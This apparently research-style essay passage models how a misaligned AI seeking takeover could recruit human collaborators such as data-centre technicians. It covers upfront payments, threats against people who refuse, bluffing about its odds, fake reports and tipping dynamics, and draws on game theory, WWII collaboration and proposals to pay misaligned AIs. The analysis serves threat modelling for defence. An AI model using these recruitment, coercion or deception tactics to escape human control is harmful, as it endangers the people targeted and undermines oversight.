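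### Paying in advance and threatening people who refuse

An AI that nobody trusts can still recruit people by paying them before the outcome is known. An upfront payment worth 10 lowers the technician's threshold for helping from 100/120 to 90/120, or 0.75. With a payment of 100, which equals her expected punishment if humans win, she would help whatever the AI's chance of winning.

Thompson reaches a similar result in his bleakest case, where the AI has only one chance to take anything from people and so has no reason to keep them productive. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays for goods in advance and people then make them. The AI also can't seize next month's silence from the technician today. It could pay her monthly, so that she stops helping if the money stops and neither side risks more than a month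 of money or help.

Thompson's AI can take back by force some of what it is owed if people default. An AI hiding in a data centre can't, and the technician it pays for help might keep the money and call the police. The AI could threaten to reveal what she had already done for it. Early on, it might have little money to offer, and its payments would leave traces that made her easier to catch.

If an AI pays a technician in advance for her help, the payment doesn't prove that the larger reward will follow. In Myerson's model, an absolute ruler who pays a new captain in advance can show that he means to keep him, since the money would be wasted on a man he planned to drop. The signal works because the ruler will need the captain in later battles. An AI's advance payment shows that it needs the technician now, but it may not need her after it wins.

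Threats against people who refuse to help also lower the threshold. If she expects a harm of 10 for refusing, should the AI win, the threshold is 100/130, or 0.77. An equal upfront payment would lower it slightly more, because the harm comes only if the AI wins. But threats can be much larger than an early AI's payments. If she expected a harm of 200, as bad as life in prison, she would switch at 0.31.

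| What the AI adds | Threshold if she gives its promise an even chance | Threshold if she expects no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Upfront payment worth 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Harm of 10 to holdouts | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Both of these | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Harm of 200 to holdouts | 0.31 | 0.33 |

With a threat that large, it hardly matters whether she believes in the reward. But threats are also hard to believe, because once the AI had won, it would gain little from hunting down everyone who had refused to help it, just as it would gain little from paying its helpers. It might not need to hunt anyone down, though, if it could leave them out when it distributed food or shelter.

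The threat also gives her a reason to help only if she thinks helping might keep her safe. The figures in the table assume that the AI would spare its helpers, even where she expects no reward. If she thinks helping gives her only an even chance of escaping a harm of 10, the threat counts for 5 and her threshold is 0.80 instead of 0.77. If she thinks the AI would kill everybody, including its helpers, the threat gives her no reason to help. An AI that wants to frighten people into helping therefore has to convince them that it would harm those who refuse and spare those who help.

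### When humans make the promises

Humans could also reward AIs. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that people promise large payments, in whatever form the AI wants, to misaligned AIs that cooperate with humans when they could have helped other AIs take power. People would pay after winning, when they would be far richer and have better tools for checking which AIs had cooperated.

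This reward is outcome-dependent too, but it depends on a human victory. In the proposal's simplest formula, an AI cooperates if

U(payment) × p > [U(takeover) − U(payment)] × e

where U is how much the AI values each outcome, p is the chance that humans win even if it defects, and e is how much its defection would add to the chance of a takeover. Suppose it values the payment at 20 and a takeover at 100, and its defection would add 5 percentage points. The right-hand side is 80 × 0.05, or 4, so it cooperates whenever p is above 0.2. Now suppose the AIs plotting the takeover offer it a reward worth 30. That adds 30 × (1 − p) to the right-hand side, and it cooperates only if p is above 0.68. Human promises, like human punishments, are weakest when an AI victory looks likely.

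Misaligned systems too weak to take over by themselves are therefore the natural ones to offer deals to. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on these systems and proposes paying them to help make later AIs safe. In a summary of the paper, one of its writers says that AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want such a deal.

The technician's objection also applies to people's promises to pay AIs. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* concedes that people who had won might not want to spend resources on paperclips for the AIs that helped them. But it expects many of those who made the promise to be alive to keep it, suggests putting the promise in writing and setting money aside now, and argues that the payment would be cheap. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* likewise argues that buying off AIs with limited appetites would take a tiny fraction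 of future resources.

Humans have one advantage over a single victorious AI in making credible promises. After a human victory, many people and governments would remain and could criticise one another for breaking a promise, which is closer to Myerson's court. However, an AI would be an outsider among them, and people might not care much if someone cheated it.

An AI may also find it hard to judge whether a human offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable to such deception because humans have so much control. A company could show an AI a forged contract or stage the whole offer as a test. A developer that had often deceived its AIs in tests would have trouble getting them to believe a real offer.

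As with the technician, one answer is to pay early. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which don't rely on long-term human promises. Having an independent trustee hold the money might also help. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* would pay an AI almost immediately for admitting that it was misaligned, perhaps with computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cared about. But it rules out giving the AI free control of anything it could use in a takeover. The AIs most interested in long-term power would want those resources, so the payments humans can safely make in advance may be worth least to the AIs they most need to win over.

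## How each defection changes the odds

So far we have treated the AI's odds of winning as fixed in the technician's calculation, but her help would improve those odds, which is why the AI seeks it. Once she keeps its machines running, a hesitant colleague has a little less to fear from human courts. If he joins her, the next person has even less to fear.

### A workforce that tips

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described riots in this way. Each person joins once a large enough share of the crowd has joined, and people differ in how large that share must be. Hausken and Ncube (2017), in *Incumbent policy, benefits provision, and the triggering and spread of revolutionary uprisings*, build his rule into a model of revolutions:

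r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(r) is the share willing to join once a share r has joined. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone willing to join a crowd of that size is already in it.

The same rule works with odds in place of crowd sizes. Suppose an AI approaches 100 people who run the data centres it needs. Each of them can see the AI's current odds of taking power and will help once those odds pass a personal threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 40% to 100%. Each helper raises the odds by half a percentage point, so all 100 together would raise them by 50 points.

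| Starting odds | Help at once | Help in the end | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 8 | 50 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 17 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.50, with an immediate cost that raises every threshold by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the odds start at 0.45, eight people have thresholds low enough to help immediately. Their help raises the odds to 0.49, which brings in seven more. Each wave is five-sixths the size of the one before, so the waves add up to six times the first. The process stops when the odds reach 0.70 and half the workforce is helping. A difference of 0.1 in the starting odds is enough to change the outcome from nobody helping to everybody helping.

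An immediate cost can stop the process before it starts. In the technician's rule, an immediate cost of C raises the threshold by C divided by (kR + T + dS). With her figures, the denominator is 120, so a cost of 12 raises the threshold by 0.1. If the odds started at 0.60, though, the AI would still recruit 83 people. The other 17 would refuse because their thresholds would be above 1.

Believers, who help whatever the odds, can set off the same process. If two of the 100 are believers and the odds start at 0.40, their help adds only 0.01, but about nine opportunists end up following them.

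These results depend heavily on how much each helper adds to the AI's odds of winning. If all 100 people together added 0.3 instead of 0.5, starting odds of 0.50 would lead 33 of them to help, not 100. A rule that two people must approve any change to a server would therefore make each helper less useful to the AI and weaken the effect of each defection on everyone else.

### Guessing what other people will do

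If each helper raised the AI's odds of winning by more, the arithmetic would not determine the outcome. Suppose the odds start at 0.35 and would rise by up to 0.7 as people helped. If nobody helps, the odds stay at 0.35 and nobody wants to help. If everybody helps, the AI is sure to win and everybody is glad to have helped. Either outcome could hold, so each person has to guess what the others will do.

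Economists met this problem in bank runs and currency attacks. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace it to two simplifying assumptions: that everyone knows the underlying situation exactly, and that everyone is certain how others will behave. They describe Carlsson and van Damme's way around it. The original example has two investors, but it also works for two technicians deciding whether to help the AI. Let θ stand for the AI's underlying strength. A technician who helps gains θ if her colleague helps too and θ − 1 if he doesn't, and one who refuses gets nothing. If θ is above 1, she should help whatever he does. If θ is below 0, she should refuse whatever he does. If θ is between 0 and 1, each does best by matching the other, so either both help or both refuse.

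Now suppose neither of them sees θ, and each has a private estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. Someone whose estimate is below 0 refuses. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 would gain almost nothing even if her colleague helped, and she thinks there is about an even chance that his estimate is below 0, in which case he will refuse. So she refuses too, which gives people with slightly higher estimates more reason to refuse. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, repeating this reasoning rules out helping at estimates below 0.15, then 0.25, then 0.31, and so on toward 0.5. People with estimates above 1 are sure to help, and the same reasoning starting from them rules out refusing at lower and lower estimates, down to 0.5.

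That leaves one cut-off, at 0.5. A technician whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks her colleague's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so she expects to gain nothing (0.5 − 0.5) by helping. The cut-off stays at 0.5 even if the errors are tiny.

When many people are deciding, the cut-off follows from a simple rule of thumb. Someone who is unsure whether to join should treat every share of others joining, from none to all, as equally likely. Morris and Shin stress that people can behave this way without working through the reasoning.

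Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* sets out the standard model for revolutions. The government falls if more than a certain share of people rebel, and a person joins if the cost of rebelling is below the private reward for success multiplied by one minus that share. With a reward of 20, the cut-off cost is 10 if half the people must rebel. If only a tenth must, it is 18, because a person at the cut-off thinks there is a 90 percent chance that at least a tenth will rebel. An AI that needs only a handful of helpers is therefore harder to stop, since the immediate cost of helping must be nearly as large as the reward to deter them.

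In a Hong Kong experiment, by contrast, Cantoni and colleagues told potential protesters that more people planned to protest than they had thought, which made them less likely to go. Shadmehr's explanation is that when a cause needs only a small share of the public, people leave it to others. Believers in an AI might do that, since they would enjoy its victory whether or not they had helped. Opportunists couldn't gain that way, because the AI rewards only its helpers. But an AI with enough helpers might stop making offers.

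### Rewards for the optimistic

The reward is fixed in these models, but in *Inspiring Regime Change*, Morris and Shadmehr (2019) let a revolutionary leader design it. Followers choose how much effort to contribute. They bear the burden of that effort whoever wins, but enjoy the reward only if the regime falls. The leader can promise rewards only up to a maximum that depends on charisma, and doesn't know how optimistic each follower is.

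Suppose the maximum reward is worth 20, and a reward worth 1 is just enough to make up for one unit of effort. The leader does best by promising 20, paid if the regime falls, to anyone who contributes at least 10 units, and nothing to anyone who contributes less. The proof uses a result by Guimaraes and Morris that when a regime is just weak enough to fall, people's estimates of the chance that it will fall are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the leader asks for 10 units, everyone who puts the chance above one half joins. That is half of the people, so the average effort is 5 units per person. If the leader asks for 15 units, only a quarter join, and if the leader asks for 5, three-quarters join, so the average is 3.75 in both cases.

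When each additional bit of effort is harder than the last, people fall into three groups under the best reward scheme. Everyone who thinks the chance of success is at least one half makes the same large effort for the full reward. Some less confident people make a smaller effort for a smaller reward, and the most pessimistic usually stay out. Morris and Shadmehr compare the first group to Lenin's vanguard and the Sons of Liberty.

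The rewards in question are psychological, such as pride in having made history, and a leader can give them to any number of people. A victorious AI could give out material rewards almost as freely. It might also do better than the leader if it talked to each recruit long enough to learn how optimistic she was, because it could then offer less to the more optimistic ones.

### Public news and private news

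People also learn from public sources, which Morris and Shin model by adding a public estimate of θ to the private ones. A technician who reads a pessimistic public report about human defences revises her own view of them. She also knows that her colleagues have read it, that they are now readier to help the AI, and that they expect the same of her. A private briefing with the same content would change only her view of the defences.

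Morris and Shin call the extra effect the publicity multiplier. Suppose the public and private estimates are equally accurate, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. If other people's choices didn't matter, a small fall in the public estimate would cancel out an equal rise in her private one. When those choices do matter, their formula implies that a small fall in a public estimate near 0.5 cancels out a private rise almost ten times as large. If the public estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the overall estimate she needs before helping rises from 0.50 to 0.78. If public news is accurate enough compared with private estimates, there is no longer a single cut-off, and once again everyone might help or nobody might.

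Some evidence for this comes from advertising. Morris and Shin report that Chwe studied advertising during the Super Bowl, where advertisers pay an exceptionally high price per viewer. Chwe found that the premium came from sellers of goods that people prefer when others buy them too, such as computers and beer, and not from sellers of batteries. Super Bowl viewers know that millions of others are watching the same advertisement. The test is indirect, and choosing a beer is very different from choosing to help an AI, but the reasoning is the same.

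### Reading the odds from bond prices

Market prices sometimes reflect how likely people think each side is to win. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy borrowed from European investors, who could expect repayment only if it won. If a bond would have been worth 60 with victory certain but traded at 25, investors were giving the Confederacy about a 42 percent chance of winning.

Oosterlinck and Weidenmier applied this reasoning to Confederate gold bonds traded in Amsterdam. They estimated that investors put the South's chance of winning at about 42 percent before its defeats at Gettysburg and Vicksburg in July 1863, and at about 15 percent by the end of that year. *Victory or repudiation?* (Mitchener, Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to other civil wars, including China's, which the Nationalists lost.

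The method assumes that the winner pays its debts and the loser's debts become worthless. If investors thought the Confederacy had only an 80 percent chance of paying if it won, a price that implied a 42 percent chance of victory would mean a chance of about 52 percent. In the technician's terms, the price measures kq, the odds of victory (q) multiplied by trust in payment (k).

Nobody has issued a bond that would be repaid only if an AI took power. Investors who feared a takeover might instead sell assets that depend on human institutions surviving, such as long-term government bonds, but the prices of those assets also move with inflation and interest rates. Prices are public, so if people blamed a sudden fall on an AI, each could conclude that the others were losing confidence. An AI with enough money might try to cause such a fall.

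### Why nobody wants to be first

In the workforce of 100, the first eight people act when the AI has a 45 percent chance of winning, so they face a 55 percent chance that humans will win and punish them. The last to join face only a 30 percent chance. The first eight get those better odds only if others follow, which they can't know when they start.

The first to act may also face a worse punishment. Leeson, in *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, studies mutinies on British merchant ships in the early eighteenth century. A crew of 13 to 17 shared the benefit of removing an abusive captain, but if the mutiny failed, the captain punished its leader hardest. In Leeson's equations, leaders and followers benefit equally from success and differ only in the penalty for failure, so every sailor prefers to follow. The same holds for the technician. If investigators were certain to convict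 whoever helped the AI first, her threshold for going first would rise from 0.83 to 0.91.

Sailors solved the problem with a document called a round robin, in which they wrote their demands inside a circle and signed around the edge so that nobody could tell who had signed first. In the 1720s one captain, Nathaniel Uring, wrote that he had searched his crew's sea chests for such a document and beaten a man he suspected of leading the plot. The circle did not protect that sailor, but it kept Uring from learning who had really begun the plot. Leeson adds that the round robin worked best in small groups, where everyone could sign at once.

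The signatures also told each sailor who else had joined, and they were good evidence because every signer risked punishment. An AI that recruits people separately can keep the order in which they joined secret, as long as nobody recovers its records. But it can't easily prove to the technician that others have joined without exposing them. If it tells her that forty of her colleagues already have, she has no safe way to check.

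### Bluffing

An AI has a lot to gain from such a claim. Suppose its true starting odds are 0.40, at which none of the 100 would help, but it convinces them that the odds are 0.50. All of them then help, which raises the true odds to 0.90, far above what the AI claimed. Judging by their thresholds, the deception harms only the 17 who would not have joined at 0.90.

However, the technician knows that the AI has a motive to exaggerate. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, study when exaggeration works on people who expect it. In their model, potential attackers see an imprecise report of a government's strength, which the government can inflate at some sacrifice. If even the first small exaggeration requires a sacrifice, the result depends on how much attackers must sacrifice to attack. When attacking requires little sacrifice, governments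 exaggerate but the same ones fall, because only those strong enough to survive anyway find it worthwhile. When it requires a moderate sacrifice, exaggeration saves some governments that would have fallen. When it requires a very large sacrifice, no government exaggerates.

So human authorities probably can't rely on a bluff to deter collaborators who have little to lose by helping an AI. A bluff would be more useful if collaborators immediately lost something by helping, and if they lost enough, the authorities wouldn't need to bluff.

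Kyriazis and Lou also find that exaggeration always helps if the first small exaggeration has no downside. The roles are reversed for an AI recruiting people against a government, so the result may not apply exactly, but small exaggerations would have almost no downside for an AI.

A bluff is harder to sustain when people have many independent sources. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) similarly finds that a regime that controls the news becomes easier to overthrow as the number of signals grows, unless controlling information has strong economies of scale. An AI might have them, since it could write a thousand false reports with little more effort than one takes. The agent that invented several identities to press a software maintainer did this on a small scale.

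### Honest evidence and hidden setbacks

Human authorities can counter a bluff by proving the AI's real odds of winning. If those odds are 0.40 and people believe they are 0.50, that proof cuts the number of helpers from 100 to none. The most persuasive evidence is the kind a weak government couldn't produce. For example, an operator could shut down every machine in a large data centre within minutes while independent observers watched. By Morris and Shin's reasoning, a public demonstration would deter more people than private briefings with the same content. A takeover attempt that failed publicly would also be good evidence, because everyone would learn that human institutions had survived it, though a more capable AI might still defeat them.

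Demonstrations may show an AI which defences to avoid. A more serious problem is that honest evidence deters people from helping the AI only if its odds of winning are low enough. If those odds had risen from 0.40 to 0.45, an accurate report would lead fifty people to help it, so officials would be tempted to hide the rise.

Once people learn that officials hide setbacks, they treat silence as bad news. Suppose half of all months bring a setback and the other half a success, and officials conceal every setback but publish four-fifths of the successes. In a month with no announcement, the chance of a setback is 83 percent. Everybody notices the silence at the same time, so it also works as a public signal. Secrecy hurts the defence directly too, because staff who haven't heard that an AI offered bribes at another company will be slower to recognise an offer when it comes.

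A short delay is easier to defend because operators may need a few days to repair a flaw before they describe it. If they then publish a full account, people have less reason to assume the worst the next time they hear nothing.

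## What past wars show about collaborators and expected winners

If the technician's rule describes real people, a threat of punishment after a war should deter more of them as the side making it gets closer to winning. The Second World War allows a rough test, because the Allies first promised to punish people who took part in German crimes when Germany held most of Europe, and they repeated the promise as Germany was losing.

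For an official who worked with the Germans, q is the chance he gave to a German victory. If he lowered it from 0.8 to 0.4, his estimate of the chance of an Allied victory would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The same Allied threat would then weigh three times as much in his decision, and any reward that depended on a German victory would weigh half as much.

### The Allied warnings

On 13 January 1942, representatives of nine occupied countries met in London and made punishing war crimes one of their main war aims, though none of them could have arrested anyone at home. On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments condemned the murder of Europe's Jews and promised that those responsible would not escape retribution. By then Soviet troops had surrounded a German army at Stalingrad. In the Moscow Declaration, at the end of October 1943, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin promised to send Germans back to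 the countries where they had committed atrocities, and warned people who had not yet taken part to stay out. By then Italy had changed sides, and the Red Army had been advancing westward for months.

So as the odds changed, the threat also became more specific and came from governments better able to carry it out. The Moscow Declaration was also mainly about Germans, so a French or Hungarian policeman might have doubted that it covered him. For these reasons a Europe-wide trend would be hard to interpret, and following particular governments is more useful.

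### Romania changes course

Romania is the clearest case because it was a German ally with its own army, not an occupied country, so its leaders could change course without German troops stopping them. Marshal Ion Antonescu was its dictator and Mihai Antonescu his deputy prime minister. Yad Vashem's *Executive Summary* of an international commission's findings estimates that between 280,000 and 380,000 Jews died in Romania and the territories it controlled, and holds the Romanian authorities mainly responsible.

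While Germany was winning, foreign disapproval made little difference. In November 1941 the American ambassador, Franklin Mott Gunther, reported that he had repeatedly warned Romania's leaders how his government would react to the killing of Jews. According to Yad Vashem's *The Holocaust in Romania*, Ion and Mihai Antonescu both expressed regret, but the killing went on. On 13 November Ion Antonescu asked a governor whether the reprisals against the Jews of Odessa had been severe enough. Yad Vashem's *The Role of Ion Antonescu* quotes him as saying of any American Jews who objected, "let them come and settle the score with me".

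In mid-1942 Ion Antonescu, Romania's dictator, believed that the Axis would win that year, and Yad Vashem traces his policy towards the Jews to that belief. Romania then had about 292,000 Jews by its own census. His government agreed to send all but about 17,000 of them, whom it considered useful or privileged, to Belzec, a death camp in occupied Poland. German officials expected the first trains to leave on 10 September.

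In late September railway officials met in Berlin to plan the transport of 200,000 Romanian Jews, but the trains never left. The plan was to send 2,000 people every two days, which would have taken more than six months. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Deportation of Romanian Jews to the Generalgouvernement* records a telegram from the Romanian railway company saying it could not attend the meeting for technical reasons and asking for a postponement.

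Another deportation order covered some 40,000 people. Jewish Virtual Library's *Recommendation to Postpone Deportation of Romanian Jewry* includes a diary entry about it, dated 10 October 1942, by Wilhelm Filderman, a leader of Romania's Jews. Filderman and a colleague argued with the police minister until two in the morning. The minister then dictated a report recommending a delay until spring because of the rain and the approaching winter, and Antonescu had approved it by the next afternoon.

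A delay suits someone who is unsure which side will win, and it left Antonescu free to deport people later if Germany's prospects improved. Instead they became much worse, and in March and April 1943 his government ended the deportations for good. At least 290,000 Romanian Jews survived.

The commission lists several causes but puts most weight on Mihai Antonescu's early realisation that the war in the east might be lost. Romanian policy began to change in October 1942, while German troops were still attacking Stalingrad, so Romania's leaders need not have believed that Germany was beaten. The rule doesn't require that belief either. If deporting the Jews seemed worthwhile to Mihai Antonescu only when he put Germany's chance of winning above 0.7, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would have changed his mind. He also had better information than most people, because Romania's army was fighting in the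 east and losing huge numbers of men.

The marshal's later decisions also changed with the course of the war. According to Yad Vashem, from the end of 1942 he tolerated and even encouraged contacts with the Allies in Lisbon, Stockholm, Ankara and Cairo, and came to see Romania's Jews as bargaining chips that could improve its image in Britain and the United States. In the summer of 1942 his government had stopped protecting Romanian Jews who lived elsewhere in German-controlled Europe, and about 5,000 of them died. It reversed that decision in the spring of 1943, and roughly 4,000 in France survived. In November 1943 it agreed to bring Jewish orphans back from Transnistria, the part of Ukraine to which it had deported their families. The Zachor Foundation's *Orphans return to Romania from Transnistria* links this change to the defeat at Stalingrad.

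Antonescu stopped deporting Jews, but not because his opinions had changed. On 1 January 1944 he told his soldiers, "We have deported no one". Five weeks later he wrote privately that he regretted not having deported all the Jews of Bessarabia and Bukovina, two provinces that Romania had taken back from the Soviet Union. His public denial suggests he thought he might have to answer for the deportations.

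### Other reasons for the Romanian halt

Many people appealed to Antonescu in the autumn of 1942, including Archbishop Balan, the royal family, foreign diplomats and opposition politicians. Yad Vashem thinks these appeals probably played a significant role and that the halt was not "strictly opportunistic".

National pride mattered too, because Romania's leaders did not want the country to look like a German puppet. Romania was competing for Transylvania with Hungary, another German ally, which had not handed over its Jews. Some ministers also worried about the economy. JTA's *Split in Rumanian Cabinet Results in Temporary Halting of Jewish Deportations* (November 1942), a news agency report, describes a cabinet divided over whether to let some Jews keep their businesses.

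The United States had also threatened reprisals against Romanians living in America if the deportations continued, and it could carry these out before the war ended. Accounts of the threat's effect differ. Jewish Virtual Library's *Romania to Deport Jews Despite American Objection* reproduces a secret report dated 24 September 1942 by Gustav Richter, the German adviser on Jewish affairs in Bucharest. He wrote that the cabinet had discussed the American letter on 16 September and decided to go ahead, "taking no notice whatsoever of external intervention". But the historian Jean Ancel, in *Plans for Deportation of the Rumanian Jews and Their Discontinuation*, finds that the letter made a strong impression on Romania's rulers. Richter was responsible for the plan and was reporting to his own ambassador, so he had reason to play down any doubts. The ministers may also have been less firm in private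 than in the meeting.

The regime also regarded the Jews of Bessarabia and Bukovina, whom it had deported and killed in 1941, as foreign enemies, whereas the plan it dropped concerned Jews in Romania's older provinces and southern Transylvania. In September 1941, when Germany was advancing quickly, Antonescu had already promised Filderman not to deport the Jews of Moldavia and Walachia, the core of the country. He was therefore less committed to this plan from the start, and a smaller change in Germany's odds of winning could have been enough to stop it.

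Appeals alone don't explain the timing, because Filderman had pleaded for the Jews of Bessarabia and Bukovina in 1941 and Antonescu had responded by publicly attacking those Jews. The worsening war probably made him more willing to listen in 1942. But we can't know how he would have responded to the same appeals that autumn if Germany had been victorious at Stalingrad.

The International Commission on the Holocaust in Romania's *Solidarity and Rescue* (2004) reports that by 1942 many senior officers and civilian leaders also realised they would need a better image if the Allies won and set up a war crimes tribunal. Others did not change their position as the war went on. In October 1943 a group of extreme nationalists was still asking Antonescu for a "radical and final solution". Some Romanians had refused to take part in the persecution of Jews when Germany looked strongest. Traian Popovici,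 the mayor of Cernăuţi, admired Antonescu but defied his orders and saved thousands of Jews from deportation. Paramon Lozan, a school principal, freed the Jews locked in his school when he learned that they were to be shot, and was killed for it.

### Who holds the country now

Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist who has studied the Greek civil war of the 1940s, argues instead that people in a civil war mostly cooperate with whoever controls the place where they live, whatever their sympathies. An armed group in firm control can protect people who cooperate, and can find and punish those who don't. A villager living under its control therefore doesn't need an opinion about who will win the war. In the technician's rule, control affects the immediate cost and the upfront payment, which don't depend on q.

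Governments' decisions about deporting Jews allow a comparison between the effects of German control and of expectations about who would win the war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Collaboration* notes that Slovak officials helped deport nearly 80 percent of Slovakia's Jews in 1942, while Italy and Hungary waited until Germany occupied them.

| Country and date | How the war looked for Germany | German occupation? | What the government did |
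|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 1942 | Good | No | Deported most of its Jews |
| Romania, summer 1942 | Good | No | Agreed to deport most of its Jews |
| Romania, October 1942 | Less certain | No | Postponed the deportations |
| Hungary, 1943 | Getting worse | No | Refused Hitler's demand |
| France, August 1943 | Bad | Yes | Refused to strip more Jews of citizenship |
| Hungary, May and June 1944 | Very bad | Yes | Deported Jews in very large numbers |
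| Hungary, July 1944 | Very bad | Yes | Halted the deportations |

Hungary in the spring of 1944 is the hardest case for the idea that people decide whether to collaborate based on who they expect to win. Germany was plainly losing when its troops occupied the country that March, yet in May and June the Hungarian authorities helped deport some 132,000 Jews to Auschwitz from northern Transylvania alone. The occupation had changed who held government posts and who could give orders, and many officials cooperated.

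In early July 1944 Hungary's head of state, Miklós Horthy, ordered a halt to the deportation of Jews. Almost all the Jews outside Budapest had already been sent away. The Allies had landed in Normandy a month before, and the Red Army was destroying a German army group in Belarus, so he had good reason to think about what would follow a German defeat. But the pope, Roosevelt and the king of Sweden had also appealed to him within the previous two weeks, American bombers had just hit Budapest, and he feared that police units gathering in the city would overthrow him. He had refused Hitler's demands in 1943, before Germany occupied Hungary, so the July order was partly a return to his earlier policy.

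In June 1942 Pierre Laval, who led France's Vichy government and worked with the Germans, said publicly that he wished for a German victory. In August 1943, a few weeks after Mussolini fell, he and the head of state, Marshal Pétain, refused to approve a law the Germans wanted, which would have stripped citizenship from Jews naturalised since 1927 and made them easier to deport. The course of the war was not the only reason for the refusal. Churchmen had protested against the deportations since the previous summer, and taking citizenship from French nationals was more sensitive than handing over foreigners. Deportations from France continued until the summer of 1944 despite the refusal.

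Control can't explain everything either. The historian István Deák notes in *Collaboration* that the Paris police, who had worked for the Germans, led the armed fight against them as the Americans approached in the summer of 1944. The Germans still held the city, so the police were acting on what they expected to happen. Deák's other example fits both explanations. German civilians in areas the Allies had taken cooperated eagerly while millions of German soldiers were still fighting. These civilians had foreign troops in their streets and could also see who was winning.

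In 1942, German troops could not force Romania's government to act, but Germany still looked strong. The government changed its policy when its leaders began to doubt that Germany would win. This is the best evidence for the technician's rule, but it comes from one government that was also under several other pressures.

### Who stayed as Germany lost

The available counts don't clearly show the number of collaborators falling as defeat approaches, though we would expect it to. Membership of Norway's collaborating party, Nasjonal Samling, peaked at roughly 43,000 in late 1943, many months after Stalingrad. Members might have stayed because the party still controlled jobs, or because leaving would not change the fact that they had joined. Total membership can stay high after recruitment slows, so the number of people joining each month would be better evidence.

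The motives of volunteers also make the counts hard to use. Deák reports that historians attribute Dutch, Norwegian and Danish enlistment in the Waffen SS, a Nazi Party armed force, less to ideology than to adventure, poverty, family problems or the appeal of the uniform. A man who wanted an escape or a wage got it when he enlisted, whoever won later, so a drop in Germany's chances would not have removed his reason for joining.

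In 1943 the Greek government that worked with the Germans began recruiting armed units called Security Battalions, which kept growing in 1944. Many of the men joined more because they feared the harm the communist-led resistance might do than because they expected Germany to win or reward them.

According to the online history encyclopedia EHNE, established elites in occupied Europe gradually withdrew their support or cooperated less effectively as German demands and resistance to them grew, and committed collaborationists replaced them. Three of these collaborationists, Joseph Darnand, Philippe Henriot and Marcel Déat, entered the Vichy government between the end of December 1943 and March 1944. An occupier can therefore lose most of its opportunists and still find people to run a government. Some French volunteers in the Waffen SS were still defending Berlin at the end of April 1945.

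Believers also held out against expected winners. Deák describes how Polish guerrillas kept fighting the Soviet occupation after 1944, when they had no hope of success. These groups were small, but an AI facing defeat, or humans facing an AI, could similarly keep a few supporters who stay loyal whatever the odds.

Most people were in neither camp, and their reactions are harder to measure. A wartime report in Time linked unrest in Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania to a growing suspicion that Germany was losing. It also attributed the Bulgarian revolt to reports that the king had agreed to send 20 divisions to fight Russia, which would have been a reason to rebel no matter who was winning.

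### Afghanistan and Syria

Afghan soldiers abandoned their government very quickly once the Taliban looked likely to win. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan, and in April 2021 President Biden announced a date. The Taliban offered Afghan soldiers money, safe passage or an amnesty if they gave up their posts, and many units surrendered with little fighting. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August.

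The US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded that the decision to withdraw was the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse. The decision reduced the army's chances of winning, because the army lost American air strikes and the contractors who kept its own aircraft flying. It also made a Taliban victory seem more likely, because many Afghans took it as a sign that the Americans were handing the country to the Taliban. Because these effects came together, the collapse alone can't show how much each mattered. Soldiers also had reasons to leave that had nothing to do with who would win, such as unpaid wages and posts that ran out of food and ammunition.

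The Taliban offered soldiers cash or a safe journey home as well as an amnesty. The soldiers could benefit from the cash or the journey at once, but the amnesty depended on the Taliban keeping their word. After the Taliban won, human rights investigators documented killings of former soldiers despite the amnesty. The soldiers who surrendered had faced a version of the technician's problem, because they gave up their weapons before they could find out whether the Taliban would keep that promise.

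In Syria an alliance of rebels attacked government territory on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December, by which time President Bashar al-Assad had fled the country. Russia, which had propped up his government, was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened his Lebanese ally Hezbollah. The rebels promised safety to soldiers who laid down their arms. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, but they had little reason to value it if they doubted the government would last until the next payday.

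Most of the soldiers who gave up in these two wars went home, and relatively few joined the winning side. The technician could likewise stop resisting without helping, although the rule gives her only two options. She could notice that somebody has hidden a row of machines and not report it. That would earn her no reward, but it would expose her to much less punishment than helping would, and it might be nearly as useful to the AI. As the AI's odds of winning rose, people like her might stop resisting it well before many of them were willing to help.

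### What the record leaves open

Control, fear and expectations of who will win usually change together, because an advancing army holds more towns, frightens more people and looks more likely to win. Few cases separate the three, and in those cases governments, rather than individuals like the technician, made most of the decisions. Unlike her, a government that deports people may also be thinking of borders and alliances.

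Researchers often can't count the collaborators. In *Every Family Has Its Freak*, Jones studied Rostov, a Russian city that German forces held for ten days in 1941 and again from July 1942 to February 1943. He concludes that nobody can determine how many residents helped the Germans. Some people worked for them to survive, and Soviet officials suspected almost anyone who had stayed.

Collaborators' own accounts of their motives are no more reliable. At his trial in 1946, Antonescu took credit for the survival of Romania's Jews. An official who stopped helping because he feared punishment would have good reason to say later that he had acted out of conscience. This bias hides the calculation that the rule describes, so the record may understate how much expectations mattered. But historians who know how the war ended may also see calculation in decisions that people made for other reasons.

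### How an AI differs from an occupying army

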